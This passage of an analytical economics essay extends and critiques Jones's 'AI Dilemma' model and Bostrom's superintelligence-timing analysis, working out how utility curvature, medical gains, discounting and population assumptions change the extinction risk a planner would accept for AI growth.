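where c* is the level of consumption at which the planner switches the AI off. Jones calls g/λ the AI benefit–cost ratio. The size of the population and the discount rate drop out of the rule because each scales the gain and the loss equally. This relies on a simplification, which is that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and survivors then consume c* forever.

With 10% growth and a 1% hazard, the ratio is 10. A year of life is worth 6 years' consumption today, so the planner runs the AI until consumption has grown enough for a year of life to be worth 10. With log utility, v rises one-for-one with the natural logarithm of consumption, so going from 6 to 10 takes a 55-fold increase in consumption. Markus' Academy, a Princeton lecture series where Jones presented the model in 2023, compares this to all the growth of the last 2,000 years. With γ = 2, v(c) = 7c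 − 1, which reaches 10 after consumption has grown by only 57%.

| γ | Consumption at the stop (today = 1) | Length of run | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6 | 40 years | 33% |
| 1.35 | 2.9 | 10.6 years | 10% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 8.1 years | 8% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 years | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 years | 2% |

Jones reports the rows for 1, 2 and 3. The other two are calculated from his formula and included because *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024), a reworking of the paper on the forum LessWrong, puts people's measured γ at around 1.5. Most of the fall in the table occurs at low values of γ. Going from γ = 1 to γ = 1.35 shortens the run by almost thirty years, while going from 2 to 3 shortens it by about two.

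At a 2% hazard every row becomes zero, because g/λ is then only 5.

### Why greater curvature never lengthens the run

The table covers one growth rate and one hazard, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on either. To see this, fix the value of a year of life today at v₀ and set today's consumption to 1. Jones's formula for the value of a year of life then becomes

v(c) = v₀ × c^(γ−1) + (c^(γ−1) − 1)/(γ − 1).

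When c is above 1, the first term rises with γ. The second does too, because it equals the area under the curve e^((γ−1)x) between x = 0 and x = log c, and a larger γ raises that curve at every positive x. (At γ = 1 the second term is log c.) So at any income above today's, and for any starting value v₀, greater curvature makes a year of life more valuable.

Running the AI a little longer changes the logarithm of expected welfare at a rate of

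g/v(c) − λ.

Greater curvature raises v(c), so it lowers this marginal gain at every point in the run. This meets the condition from monotone comparative statics for a safe direction, so the best run gets shorter or stays the same length, and the total risk falls or stays the same. The result holds even if growth comes in bursts and the hazard rises and falls, as long as neither depends on γ and consumption never drops below today's level.

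γ affects the decision only through v(c), because the marginal gain depends only on the growth rate, the hazard and v(c). Two planners with different utility functions would therefore run the AI for the same time if they put the same value on a year of life at each income. For example, a planner with log utility who values a year of life today at 9.5 years' consumption would run the AI for 5 years, about as long as a planner with γ = 2 who values it at 6. A more robust way to state Jones's finding is that the more the value of life rises as people get richer, the less time the AI should run. Curvature is one reason the value of life might rise.

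Economists can estimate γ from how investors treat risky shares, but the model depends on how much more people pay for safety when their incomes rise. Under the formula, a 1% rise in consumption from today's level increases the dollar value a person places on a year of life by about (γ + 1/v₀)%, which is 1.2% with log utility and 2.2% with γ = 2. Comparing what richer and poorer people pay to avoid small risks would test this directly.

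### Whose income the calibration uses

The proof compares planners who agree about the value of life at today's consumption. Jones matches his formula to the average American, so this level is higher than what most people in the world consume. Below it, the order of the curves reverses, and a higher γ implies a lower value of life. Someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at 5.3 years of their own consumption if γ = 1, at 2.5 if γ = 2, and at 1.1 if γ = 3.

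This can reverse the effect of curvature on the risk worth taking. In a society at half of American consumption, with 10% growth from AI and a hazard of 2% a year (g/λ = 5), a planner with log utility never runs the AI. The best run is 5.4 years with γ = 2 and 6.1 years with γ = 3, so greater curvature now justifies more risk. This happens because greater curvature makes an extra dollar more valuable to people below the American average and less valuable to people above it. The reversal disappears at a hazard of 1%, because the planner then runs the AI until consumption is well above the American level.

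Jones draws the broader conclusion that poor people would be more willing to gamble. In SIEPR's account, he adds that the entrepreneurs who design AI systems may tolerate more risk than the average person. The sign result is about how one population's decision would change with its curvature. It is not safe to use it to compare a rich country with low curvature to a poor one with high curvature, because income differs too.

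### A limit on total risk when nobody knows the hazard

Jones calls his hazards made up, so a result that holds for every hazard would be more useful than his table. His formula contains one, although he doesn't report it. The total risk that the planner accepts depends on the growth rate and the hazard only through their ratio. With γ = 2, for example, the hazard added up over the whole run is

λT* = log((g/λ + 1)/7) / (g/λ).

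A safer AI has two effects on this total. Each year is less dangerous, but the planner also runs the AI for more years.

| Benefit–cost ratio, g/λ | Total risk, γ = 1 | Total risk, γ = 2 | Total risk, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or less | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 33% | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| 17 | 48% | 5.4% | 2.9% |
| 50 | 59% | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 61% | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Across all hazard levels, the most total risk a planner accepts is about 5.4% with γ = 2 and about 2.9% with γ = 3, both at a ratio close to 17. The maximum is 12.7% with γ = 1.35 and 9.7% with γ = 1.5.

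With log utility there is no peak. The planner runs the AI for 1/λ − v₀/g years, so the total hazard is 1 − 6λ/g. As the AI gets safer, this rises toward 1, which corresponds to a 63% chance of extinction. If the hazard were one in a million per year, the planner would run the AI for just under a million years at 10% growth, and humanity would probably not survive. I doubt anyone would endorse that plan. It follows from assuming that every doubling of income is worth the same, no matter how rich people already are.

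The limits depend on how much people value life today. If a year of life is worth 3 years' consumption instead of 6, the peak at γ = 2 rises to 9.7%, and if it is worth 9, the peak falls to about 3.8%. The limits also assume steady growth and a steady hazard. An AI whose benefits came mostly at the end of a short, dangerous period could justify more risk, up to the 14% bound set by the ceiling alone.

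### The corner, and ordinary growth

In Jones's first model, a planner never starts the AI if g/λ is below v₀, whatever the curvature of utility. All the planners value a year of life at 6 today, so they all refuse at any hazard above 1.7%. It is a little suspicious that someone who sees almost no value in extra riches and someone who wants them without limit would have the same threshold.

It comes from the assumption that there is no growth without AI. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024), a forum post that summarises and extends Jones's paper, lets consumption grow by 2% a year whenever the AI is off and spreads the extinction risk over the years the AI runs. With nearly logarithmic utility, these changes cut the optimal running time from 37 years to 15. Consumption now grows even without the AI, so the AI is worth only the growth it adds, and extinction destroys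 a richer future than in Jones's model.

In this version, the planner starts the AI only if

(g − g₀)/λ > v₀ + (g₀/D) × (1 + (γ − 1)v₀),

where g₀ is growth without AI and D is the discount rate. The second term on the right contains γ. With g₀ and D both at 2% and 10% growth from AI, the highest hazard at which the planner would start is 1.14% a year with log utility, 0.62% with γ = 2 and 0.42% with γ = 3. Curvature therefore matters for whether to begin as well as for when to stop, and it works in the same direction. These thresholds also mean that at a 1% hazard, Jones's run of 4.5 years at γ = 2 shrinks to nothing. In fact, it shrinks to nothing at any discount rate below 7%. The sign is clearly more robust here than the number.

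### When the planner never stops

Jones concentrates on γ = 1 and above. When γ is below 1, the stopping rule can fail. As consumption grows without limit, the value of a year of life settles at 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9 and 2 if γ is 0.5. If g/λ is above that level, the value of life either never reaches g/λ or doesn't stay above it, and expected welfare grows forever as the run gets longer. The probability of survival falls towards zero, but the survivors' wealth rises fast enough to outweigh this.

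If γ is also below about 0.83 (1 − 1/v₀), v falls as people get richer, and checking one year at a time gives the wrong answer. Take γ = 0.5, with 10% growth and a 2% hazard. The first year of AI is not worth the risk, since g/λ is 5 and a year of life is worth 6, so a planner who looked only one year ahead would never start. But a run longer than about 11 years has higher expected welfare than no run, and a run of 100 years has almost seven times the expected welfare of no run, despite an 86% chance of extinction.

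The rule that the planner stops at v(c*) = g/λ is therefore reliable only when v rises with consumption and eventually passes g/λ. Even when these conditions fail, the marginal gain from running the AI still falls as γ rises, so a planner with higher curvature never chooses a longer run than a planner with lower curvature, counting "forever" as the longest run.

### Adopting AI all at once

In the adoption model, where the only danger is the one-time risk on the first day, consumption grows at g₀ without AI and at a faster rate with it. The planner adds up everyone's utility over time, marked down at the rate D. With today's consumption at 1, the total per person alive today is

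U(g) = ū/D − 1/((γ − 1) × (D + (γ − 1)g)), with ū = v₀ + 1/(γ − 1).

The first part is what people would get if they lived at the ceiling of utility from the first day. The second part is how far they fall short of it, and faster growth closes the gap sooner. The planner adopts AI if the probability of survival times U with AI exceeds U without it, so the risk cutoff is

δ* = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI).

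When γ = 2, the ceiling is 7 and D is 2%, so life at the ceiling is worth 350. With 2% growth and no AI, U is 25 lower, or 325. With 10% growth, it is 8.3 lower, or 341.7. The planner would therefore accept a risk of up to 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. If AI made consumption infinite on the first day, U would be 350 and the cutoff would be 7.1%.

| γ | Cutoff, 10% growth | Cutoff, infinite consumption |
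|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% |
| 1.35 | 13.8% | 23.9% |
| 1.5 | 10.3% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

All of these cutoffs assume that AI leaves mortality from other causes unchanged. They are much higher if AI also lengthens lives. Jones uses γ = 1.01 to approximate log utility. With γ at exactly 1, the cutoffs are 36% and 100%. The rows for γ = 1.35 and γ = 1.5 again come from his formula.

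A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth* compared these cutoffs with computer scientist Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter" of 0.02 and noted that some of them are much higher. Only the bottom row of the table is close to 0.02.

For infinite consumption, the cutoff simplifies to

δ* = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v₀) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g₀/D),

and both factors fall as γ rises. The direction is the same for any finite growth rate above g₀. Greater curvature shrinks gains at high incomes by a larger proportion than gains at low incomes, and the extra gains from AI come at higher incomes, on average, than the gains from ordinary growth. The cutoff for infinite consumption also falls when life today is more valuable and when growth without AI is faster, in both cases because extinction destroys more.

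The size of the cutoff is much less certain. If a year of life is worth between 3 and 9 years' consumption, the cutoff for 10% growth ranges from 29% to 50% with log utility, from 7% to 17% with γ = 1.5, and from 3.4% to 8.7% with γ = 2. Log utility, which has no ceiling, always gives a higher cutoff than the other two across this range, so the effect of a ceiling is robust to the value of life. The difference between moderate values of γ is not robust, because a planner with γ = 1.5 and a high value of life accepts less risk than one with γ = 2 and a low value of life.

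With γ at 2 or 3, a technological singularity, in which growth becomes infinite, justifies only a little more risk than 10% growth does. Jones presents this as a surprise because a singularity seems as though it should justify almost any gamble. He told SIEPR that 10% a year "would be just as good as a singularity", and harsimony likewise finds that going from 10% to infinite growth barely changes the results. With γ = 2 this is nearly right, since 10% growth provides 98% of the welfare of infinite consumption. With γ = 1.5 it provides 93%, and the risk cutoff rises by more than half, from 10.3% for 10% growth to 16.7% for infinite consumption. With γ = 1.01 it provides only 10%. The claim therefore depends on a higher γ than the one harsimony thinks people have.

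These cutoffs come from the working paper of November 2023. Jones (2024) published the analysis as *The AI Dilemma* in American Economic Review: Insights. When Jones summarised that article in a talk in August 2025, he gave a 33% risk for log utility and a cutoff of "2% or less" for γ of 2 or 3. The 33% matches the total risk from the forty-year run, but "2% or less" fits the working paper only at γ = 3. A 2% cutoff at γ = 2 would require a year of life to be worth about 16 years' consumption, or a discount rate of about 0.45%. Anyone who quotes "about 5%" as Jones's answer should therefore quote the inputs too. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a talk at the International Monetary Fund, Jones (2025) gave this finding without a number, saying that only a small risk is worth taking because living standards are already high and returns diminish. That version is consistent with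 every row of the table from γ = 2 upwards, and arguably with γ = 1.5.

### One parameter with several jobs

An economist might object that γ sets three things at once in the standard formula: how much less a dollar is worth to a person as they get richer, how strongly they dislike risk, and how willing they are to let consumption vary over time. As *Consumption and Investment in Incomplete Markets with Epstein-Zin Preferences in Infinite Horizon* (2026) explains, a modeller therefore can't change an investor's exposure to risk without also changing how the investor spreads consumption over time. If Jones's planner becomes more cautious as γ rises, the cause could be dislike of risk or lack of interest in great wealth, and these have different implications.

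In 1989, Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin developed a form of utility with separate parameters for risk and for variation over time. It is recursive, meaning that the value of today depends on today's consumption and on the value of tomorrow. Climate economists already use it. *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks* (2015) adopted it as a measure of social welfare because the usual additive formula does badly at explaining what people will pay to avoid risk.

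Epstein–Zin preferences don't easily extend to extinction. In the standard version, the planner raises the value of each possible future to the power 1 − γ, where γ measures only aversion to risk, and takes the average. If extinction has a value of zero and γ is above 1, this means raising zero to a negative power, which makes the average infinite. The planner then treats even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction as though it were certain. Death also causes problems in pension models. *Collectivised Post-Retirement Investment* (2019) points out that with the simplest Epstein–Zin preferences, people's view of what counts as an adequate pension is tied to their aversion to monetary risk. Jones's constant ū avoids this problem by setting the value of being alive separately.

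It is possible to keep ū and still separate the two attitudes. Let the planner calculate U as before, and then judge gambles by the average of U^(1−k), where k is an additional aversion to risk. Jones's model is the case k = 0. For any k below 1, the new cutoff satisfies

1 − δₖ = (1 − δ*)^(1−k).

With k = 0.5 and 10% growth, the cutoff falls from 36% to 20% with log utility, from 10.3% to 5.3% with γ = 1.5, and from 4.9% to 2.5% with γ = 2. Greater risk aversion lowers the cutoff at any given γ. Greater curvature still lowers it at any given k, so the sign result holds when curvature and risk aversion are separated.

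The separation also shows which of the two attitudes produces Jones's most striking contrast. With log utility, the cutoff for infinite consumption is 100%, and extra caution about gambles does not lower it for any k below 1, because the prize is still unlimited. The contrast therefore depends on whether the value of consumption has a ceiling. A planner so risk-averse that the value of U itself approached a limit would refuse the gamble, but only because there would then be a ceiling on the value of U. Economists, including Jones, often call γ "risk aversion", which is misleading in this setting.

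Jones's planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, since each person has the same chance of dying either way. Jones acknowledges that many people feel the two are different, and that this could justify lower cutoffs. The parameter k can also represent the instinct that losing everyone is worse than losing the same number on average. A planner with k = 0.5 would accept the certain death of 19% of the population to avoid a 10% chance of extinction, though few people would be comfortable with that either.

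### Incomes that nobody has observed

I think the more serious objection is that the ceiling is an extrapolation. Economists estimate γ from choices at incomes that people have had, and the model then applies the same formula to consumption fifty times higher, or infinite. Some LessWrong readers of Jones's paper rejected it for this reason. One argued that today's correlation between wealth and welfare cannot predict the value of lives after a singularity, when some people might be digital and able to copy themselves.

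In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, the economist Philip Trammell gives a more precise version of the objection. He imagines a society called the Golden Horde, after the Mongol state, whose only consumption good is horses. If its economists had studied how welfare depends on consumption, they would probably have found that welfare levels off as consumption rises, as researchers find today. This would have been true of horses, but they would have been wrong to conclude that no one in a future society could be much better off than a Mongol with unlimited horses, because later societies invented other things to consume.

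Houlden suggests including this in Jones's model by letting the ceiling ū rise over time as new products appear. Someone with infinite wealth today can probably live better than someone with infinite wealth a thousand years ago, because of new medicines, foods and electronics.

Raising the ceiling on utility greatly increases the cutoff. With γ = 2, infinite consumption and a ceiling of 7, the cutoff is 7%. If AI also brings products that raise the ceiling by 10%, to 7.7, the cutoff more than doubles, to 16%. If they raise it to 14, so that the best possible life is twice as good, the cutoff is 54%. These figures assume that the products would never arrive without AI. If they would have arrived anyway in fifty years, the 54% cutoff falls to 35%, because AI only brings them sooner.

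Curvature then has much less influence. With the same gain of 7 units from new products, the cutoff is 56% at γ = 1.5, 54% at γ = 2 and 53% at γ = 3. With a gain of 20 units, the cutoff falls from 76.2% to 75.9% and then rises to 76.1%. The proof for the adoption model assumed that AI helps people only by letting them consume more of what already exists. Without that assumption, greater curvature no longer reliably lowers the cutoff, though by the point where this pattern fails, the effect of curvature is too small to matter.

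Trammell's argument also bears on the first objection. Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), a blog post that quotes the abstract of his paper, describes a puzzle about saving. If extra consumption loses its value very quickly, people who expect to be richer should save little, but they save a lot. New products would explain this, since money will be worth more when there are better things to buy. So utility could be steeply curved at any one moment and much less curved over the long run. If so, even an accurate estimate of a high γ from today's choices would be the wrong input for a decision about the distant future. The abstract adds that standard models overstate how far growth will lead people to switch from consumption to other goods. Safety is one of those goods, and Jones's planner stops because of the switch towards it.

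There are two reasons not to treat this objection as a case for taking more risk. Nobody knows how much new products will raise the ceiling on utility, so the objection replaces one uncertain input with another that is harder to measure. And once people have new products, they have more to lose in a catastrophe. The planner's rule in the first model still applies if we state it in terms of utility. Another year of AI is worthwhile only if it raises utility, measured relative to death, by a larger percentage than the hazard. Today, growth of 10% raises utility by 1.7% a year, which exceeds a hazard of 1%. After twenty years of such growth with γ = 2 and no new products, it would raise utility by only 0.2% a year, and the planner would continue only if new products supplied the other 0.8%.

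## Longer lives and the discount rate

Most of the cutoffs so far assume that AI makes people richer but not healthier. Jones thinks an AI capable of 10% growth would surely produce medical advances, and he points to systems that already help with protein folding and drug discovery. His adoption model therefore includes a case in which successful AI halves ordinary mortality, from 1% to 0.5% a year. If the chance of dying is constant from year to year, this doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

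With 10% growth, halving mortality raises the risk cutoff from 4.9% to 29% at γ = 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% at γ = 3. The table also includes a case that Jones doesn't report, calculated from his formula, in which AI halves mortality but leaves growth at the ordinary 2%.

| γ | 10% growth only | Halved mortality only | Both | Infinite consumption and halved mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 28% | 57% | 95% |
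| 1.5 | 10.3% | 26.5% | 33.7% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 25.8% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 25.4% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

At γ = 2 or 3, almost all of the new cutoff comes from the fall in mortality. An AI that halved mortality but did not raise growth would justify nearly as much risk as one that also brought infinite wealth.

The reason is that utility has a ceiling. With γ = 2, getting richer can add at most one unit of utility to a year of life, while an extra year adds at least 6. Jones describes mortality reductions as "in the same units" as extinction risk. In his first model, a person who faces a hazard λ from AI and a mortality rate m from everything else survives T years with probability e^(−(λ+m)T), so only the sum of the two rates matters. Jones made the same point in an August 2025 talk, saying that each person dies from either cancer or AI.

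Houlden shows that if the population also grows at a rate n while the AI runs, the planner in the first model stops when v(c*) = g/(λ − n), so population growth cancels part of the hazard λ. With g = 10%, λ = 1% and γ = 2, population growth of 0.5% a year lengthens the optimal run of the AI from 4.5 years to 11. If n is as large as λ, the planner never switches the AI off.

### A floor under the cutoff

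Write m₀ for mortality without AI and m₁ for mortality with it, and let D₀ and D₁ be the effective discount rates that go with them. For an AI that brings infinite consumption, Jones's cutoff splits into two parts:

δ* = (m₀ − m₁)/D₀ + D₁/(D₀ + (γ − 1)g₀) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v₀).

The medical part, (m₀ − m₁)/D₀, is 0.5%/2%, or 25%. The consumption part, which is everything after the plus sign, adds 5.4 percentage points at γ = 2 and 1.9 at γ = 3.

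To see where the 25% comes from, suppose a society already lives at the ceiling of utility, so more consumption has no value to it. At Jones's effective discount rate of 2%, its future is worth 50 years at the ceiling. Halving mortality lowers the rate to 1.5% and raises that value to 66.7 years. A 75% chance of 66.7 years is worth the same as a certain 50, so this society would accept a risk of up to 25%. The height of the ceiling doesn't affect this result because it multiplies both values equally.

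The medical part therefore doesn't depend on the curvature of utility, the value of a year of life or the growth rate without AI. The cutoff for finite growth is also at least as high as the medical part, provided that AI doesn't slow growth.

Greater curvature still lowers the cutoff, because the consumption part shrinks as γ rises, but it matters much less than it does without medical gains. Raising γ from 1.5 to 3 lowers the cutoff for infinite consumption from 16.7% to 2.6% without medical gains, but only from 37.5% to 26.9% with halved mortality. Uncertainty about the value of life also matters less. If a year of life is worth between 3 and 9 years' consumption, the cutoff at γ = 2 lies between 29% and 34% with halved mortality, and between 5% and 12.5% without medical gains. Curvature remains as important as before only near log utility.

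The 25% figure is still unreliable. If ρ − b is zero, the floor is 50%, and if it is 3%, the floor is 12.5%. If AI cuts mortality by a tenth instead of a half, the floor in Jones's calibration is 5%. The answer now depends mainly on how much medicine improves and how heavily the planner discounts the future, and neither is easier to estimate than γ.

### When a lower discount rate raises the cutoff

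Without medical gains, lowering ρ − b from 1% to −0.45% reduces the cutoff for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1% at γ = 2, because extinction is then a greater loss. With halved mortality, the same change raises the cutoff from 30% to 91% at γ = 2 and from 27% to 91% at γ = 3.

The lower rate makes the medical gain very large. The effective discount rate is now 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it. For a society at the ceiling, the future is therefore worth 182 years without AI and 2,000 years with it. A planner who compares those two numbers will accept any risk below 91%.

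This also reverses the earlier limit result, in which the cutoff falls to zero along with the effective discount rate. If AI permanently lowers mortality by any amount, the cutoff instead approaches 100% as the effective discount rate with AI approaches zero.

Jones reports results only for no medical gain and for halved mortality, but his formula also gives the point between them at which the direction changes.

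| Fall in annual mortality (percentage points) | Life expectancy with AI | Cutoff with ρ − b = 1% | Cutoff with ρ − b = −0.45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 years | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| 0.01 | 101 years | 7.6% | 4.8% |
| 0.03 | 103 years | 8.5% | 8.4% |
| 0.05 | 105 years | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| 0.1 | 111 years | 11.8% | 20.7% |
| 0.5 | 200 years | 30.4% | 91.2% |

*Infinite consumption, γ = 2. The rows between the first and the last are calculated from Jones's formula.*

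At γ = 2, the two cutoffs are equal when mortality falls by 0.031 percentage points, from 1% to about 0.97% a year, which adds about three years to life expectancy. The required fall is 0.063 points at γ = 1.5 and 0.012 points at γ = 3, where it adds just over a year. These figures compare two discount rates, and the cutoff need not move in one direction between them. When mortality falls by 0.031 points and γ = 2, the cutoff drops from 8.6% to 7.7% as the effective rate without AI falls from 2% to about 1%, then rises back to 8.6% as the rate falls further.

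Anyone who expects powerful AI to extend lives by more than a few years therefore can't use this model to argue that concern for the future is a reason for more caution. But the opposite conclusion, that concern for the future justifies enormous risks, depends on how one interprets the discount rate.

### Later generations and later years of life

Jones's formula uses the same rate to discount the later years of people's own lives and the lives of people not yet born. Houlden summarises a version of the model in which each person discounts their own future at one rate and the planner discounts later generations at another, the social discount rate.

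Suppose people discount their own future at 1% a year. When utility is at its ceiling, a life with 1% mortality is worth 50 years, and one with 0.5% mortality is worth 66.7. AI raises the value of every life by a third, in this generation and all later ones, so the weight on later generations cancels out of the comparison. Houlden uses this to explain why the cutoffs for high γ settle near 25%.

In this version, lowering the social discount rate no longer raises the cutoff. If the number of births is the same with and without AI, the cutoff at γ = 2 is about 28% when the planner discounts later generations at 2% a year, and it falls towards 25% as that rate goes to zero. This fits Jones's 2025 talk, in which he gave a cutoff of 25% for halved mortality at γ = 3 and said it holds even if the social discount rate falls to zero. The 2023 paper's figure for a low discount rate was 91%.

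The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of discounting. Giving more weight to later generations lowers the cutoff, with or without medical gains, but giving more weight to the later years of each person's life raises it once AI lengthens lives by more than a small amount. Whether a lower "discount rate" raises or lowers the cutoff can therefore depend on which kind is meant.

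### Longer lives or more people

The 2023 model holds the birth rate per person constant, so when fewer people die, annual population growth is permanently half a percentage point higher. This produces the 91%. At an effective discount rate of 0.05%, half the welfare in the world with AI arrives more than 1,386 years from now. By then, the population would be about a thousand times as large as without AI.

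Jones anticipates the objection and offers an example to show that it isn't important. Suppose a fixed number of people are born each year, each lives for a fixed number of years, and nobody discounts the future. If AI doubles lifespans, the population eventually doubles and then stays constant. A planner who adds up everyone's wellbeing would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction to double lifespans.

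The example removes the endless growth, but it still gives the planner twice as many people. A harder test lets births fall by as much as deaths, so the population follows the same path with or without AI. Then ρ − b + m doesn't change, the medical part of the cutoff disappears, and the cutoff for infinite consumption at γ = 2 drops from 30% back to 7.1%. The planner counts the wellbeing of everyone alive at each moment, so longer lives have value in this formula only because they increase the number of people alive. The planner is indifferent between one life of 200 years and two consecutive lives of 100.

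Harsimony revises the population assumption, arguing that an AI that can double lifespans can surely change the birth rate too. The post replaces births and deaths with a single rate of population growth. The acceptable risk then rises linearly with that rate, and fast enough growth would justify a risk above 100%, which makes no sense. When AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the planner accepts a 52% risk, compared with 30% in the original model.

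Harsimony then lets each additional person add less value than the last. The accepted risk falls to 36% if value rises with the logarithm of population, and to 8% with a more sharply curved function. The 36% is doubtful because the calculation sets today's population to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so the people now alive have no value. Still, the range from 8% to 52% shows how much the accepted risk depends on an ethical question about population size that medical evidence can't answer.

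A risk of individual death may also be less bad than an equal risk of extinction. Growiec and Prettner (2025) distinguish the two because people can hedge against their own mortality by having children, partially or fully depending on the setup, but children are no protection against extinction. If that is right, reducing ordinary mortality by one percentage point is worth less than reducing extinction risk by the same amount, and the trade-off behind Jones's result is less favourable than one for one.

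### Counting only people alive today

The population problem doesn't arise if the planner counts only people who already exist. Births then don't affect the calculation, and the effective discount rate is people's own discount rate plus their mortality rate. With both at 1%, the formula gives the same numbers as Jones's baseline, a floor of 25% and a cutoff of 30% at γ = 2. His main result about mortality therefore still holds when future people aren't counted, but the 91% figure doesn't, because it would require people to care more about their distant future than their near future.

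The reversal still occurs, but it is weaker. If people stop discounting their own future, the cutoff for infinite consumption at γ = 2 rises from 30% to 52% with halved mortality but falls from 7.1% to 4.8% without it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this approach much further. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of existing people, and leaves future generations for later work. People alive today can expect about 40 more years on average. He assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, would lead to rejuvenation medicine that holds everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy would then be around 1,400 years. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, with a probability x that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

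(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97%.

If the gain is only 20 years, from 40 expected years to 60, the cutoff is one third. Bostrom also lets the quality of life differ. If life after a successful launch is twice as good, the cutoff for the 20-year gain rises to two thirds, while the 97% cutoff barely changes.

Bostrom's test is the medical part of Jones's cutoff with the discount rate set to zero. Mortality falls from 1/40 to 1/1,400 a year, and the fall divided by the starting rate is 97%. Putting both in the same formula shows how much the result depends on leaving out discounting.

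| People's own discount rate | 40 years to 60 | 100 years to 200 (Jones) | 40 years to 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 50% | 97% |
| 1% | 24% | 25% | 69% |
| 3% | 15% | 12.5% | 44% |

Bostrom uses 3% as his medium discount rate in later models, where the planner can also wait for safer systems. The 97% figure comes from his simplest model, and he says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

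Still, he argues that developing superintelligence reasonably soon would raise our life expectancy, even on very pessimistic assumptions about the risk. In the working paper he writes that this becomes "clear", but in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he writes only that it becomes "plausible". The weaker word seems right, because the claim depends on how many years the medicine would add to our lives.

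An average also hides large differences between people. If success adds 20 years to everyone's life, someone with 10 years left should accept a risk of up to 67%, while someone with 60 years left should accept only up to 25%. A single cutoff for the whole population would force young people into a gamble that appeals mainly to the old and the sick.

### Whether a thousand years is worth 25 times as much as forty

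Both calculations assume that a lifespan's value is proportional to its length. Bostrom doubts that most people value their lives this way, because he thinks few would accept a coin toss that doubles their remaining lifespan on heads and kills them immediately on tails. The planner in Jones's fixed-births example, however, is indifferent between taking and refusing this bet.

Bostrom therefore adds curvature to the value of life-years, with a parameter of 0.26 that he describes as typical of the health-economics literature. In his simple test, with life expectancy treated as a guaranteed lifespan, this lowers the cutoff from 50% to 40% for doubling a life and from 33% to 26% for going from 40 years to 60. For a 35-fold increase in lifespan, the cutoff falls only from 97% to 93%, because the curvature is too mild to offset so large a gain.

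A ceiling on the value of a life could limit the risk worth taking. If the best possible life is worth k times the life people can already expect, the risk worth taking for it is at most 1 − 1/k, however long that life is. This limit is 50% for k = 2 and 9% for k = 1.1. The ceiling on consumption does not limit Jones's result in this way because his model has no ceiling on years of life.

Bostrom discusses one view that would impose such a ceiling, which he calls the "full cup": dying before about seventy is a misfortune, but living much longer adds little. He rejects it, arguing that extra years seem unattractive now because old age brings illness and loneliness, which successful AI might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that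 old people value their remaining months, but we can infer little from it about how anyone would value a ninth century of life, and the 97% depends on centuries like that.

### Medical gains without superintelligence

Jones and Bostrom compare a world with dangerous AI and much better medicine to a world in which mortality never improves. Jones holds mortality without AI at 1% forever, and Bostrom's basic test holds it at 2.5%. But medicine has long been improving without superintelligence, and the protein-folding and drug-discovery systems that Jones mentions are specialised tools. If safer methods can produce the same cures, the dangerous AI's only medical benefit is that the cures arrive sooner.

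Suppose that ordinary research and specialised AI would halve mortality anyway, τ years later than the dangerous AI would. The medical part of Jones's cutoff then becomes

(m₀ − m₁)/D₀ × (1 − e^(−D₀τ)).

| When mortality would halve without the dangerous AI | Medical part | Cutoff for infinite consumption, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Never (Jones) | 25% | 30% |
| In 50 years | 16% | 21% |
| In 20 years | 8% | 14% |
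| In 10 years | 5% | 10% |
| At the same time | 0% | 6% |

The same correction applies to Bostrom's test. His cutoff falls from 97% to 38% if rejuvenation medicine would arrive in 20 years without superintelligence, and to 21% if it would arrive in 10. Both cutoffs are still high because many people would die before it arrived.

Bostrom accepts that an anti-aging breakthrough, whether from specialised AI or ordinary research, could push the best launch date back considerably as soon as it became foreseeable. He thinks substantial gains are unlikely to come quickly, since new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach people around the world. He considers such gains more plausible if advanced AI is still decades away. He works out what would follow from a breakthrough but doesn't estimate how probable one is, although his conclusion is very sensitive to that probability.

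His point about clinical trials also weakens the case for the dangerous AI, because its treatments would have to be tested and distributed too. In Jones's model, mortality halves on the day of adoption. If the halving came 20 years after adoption, and would never happen otherwise, the medical part would be 18% instead of 25%. Superintelligence might shorten the trials, but then the model would need an estimate of how much faster it would deliver treatments than the best safer alternative, and neither paper provides one.

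Jones ended his 2025 talk by asking whether society could reduce the risk by focusing on narrow AI, with medical research as his example. That would add a third option to a model that has only two. If narrow AI can provide most of the medical gains with little of the danger, the main remaining reason to build the riskier system is extra consumption, and the low cutoffs that hold when γ is 2 or 3 apply again.

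## Waiting for safer systems and learning about harms

The cutoffs so far come from a choice between launching a dangerous AI now and never launching it. A planner who can also wait may do better, because researchers can use the time to make the system safer, but people keep dying of other causes in the meantime. Bostrom compares the planner to a patient with severe heart disease, who can put off a risky operation until a better surgeon is available but may die first.

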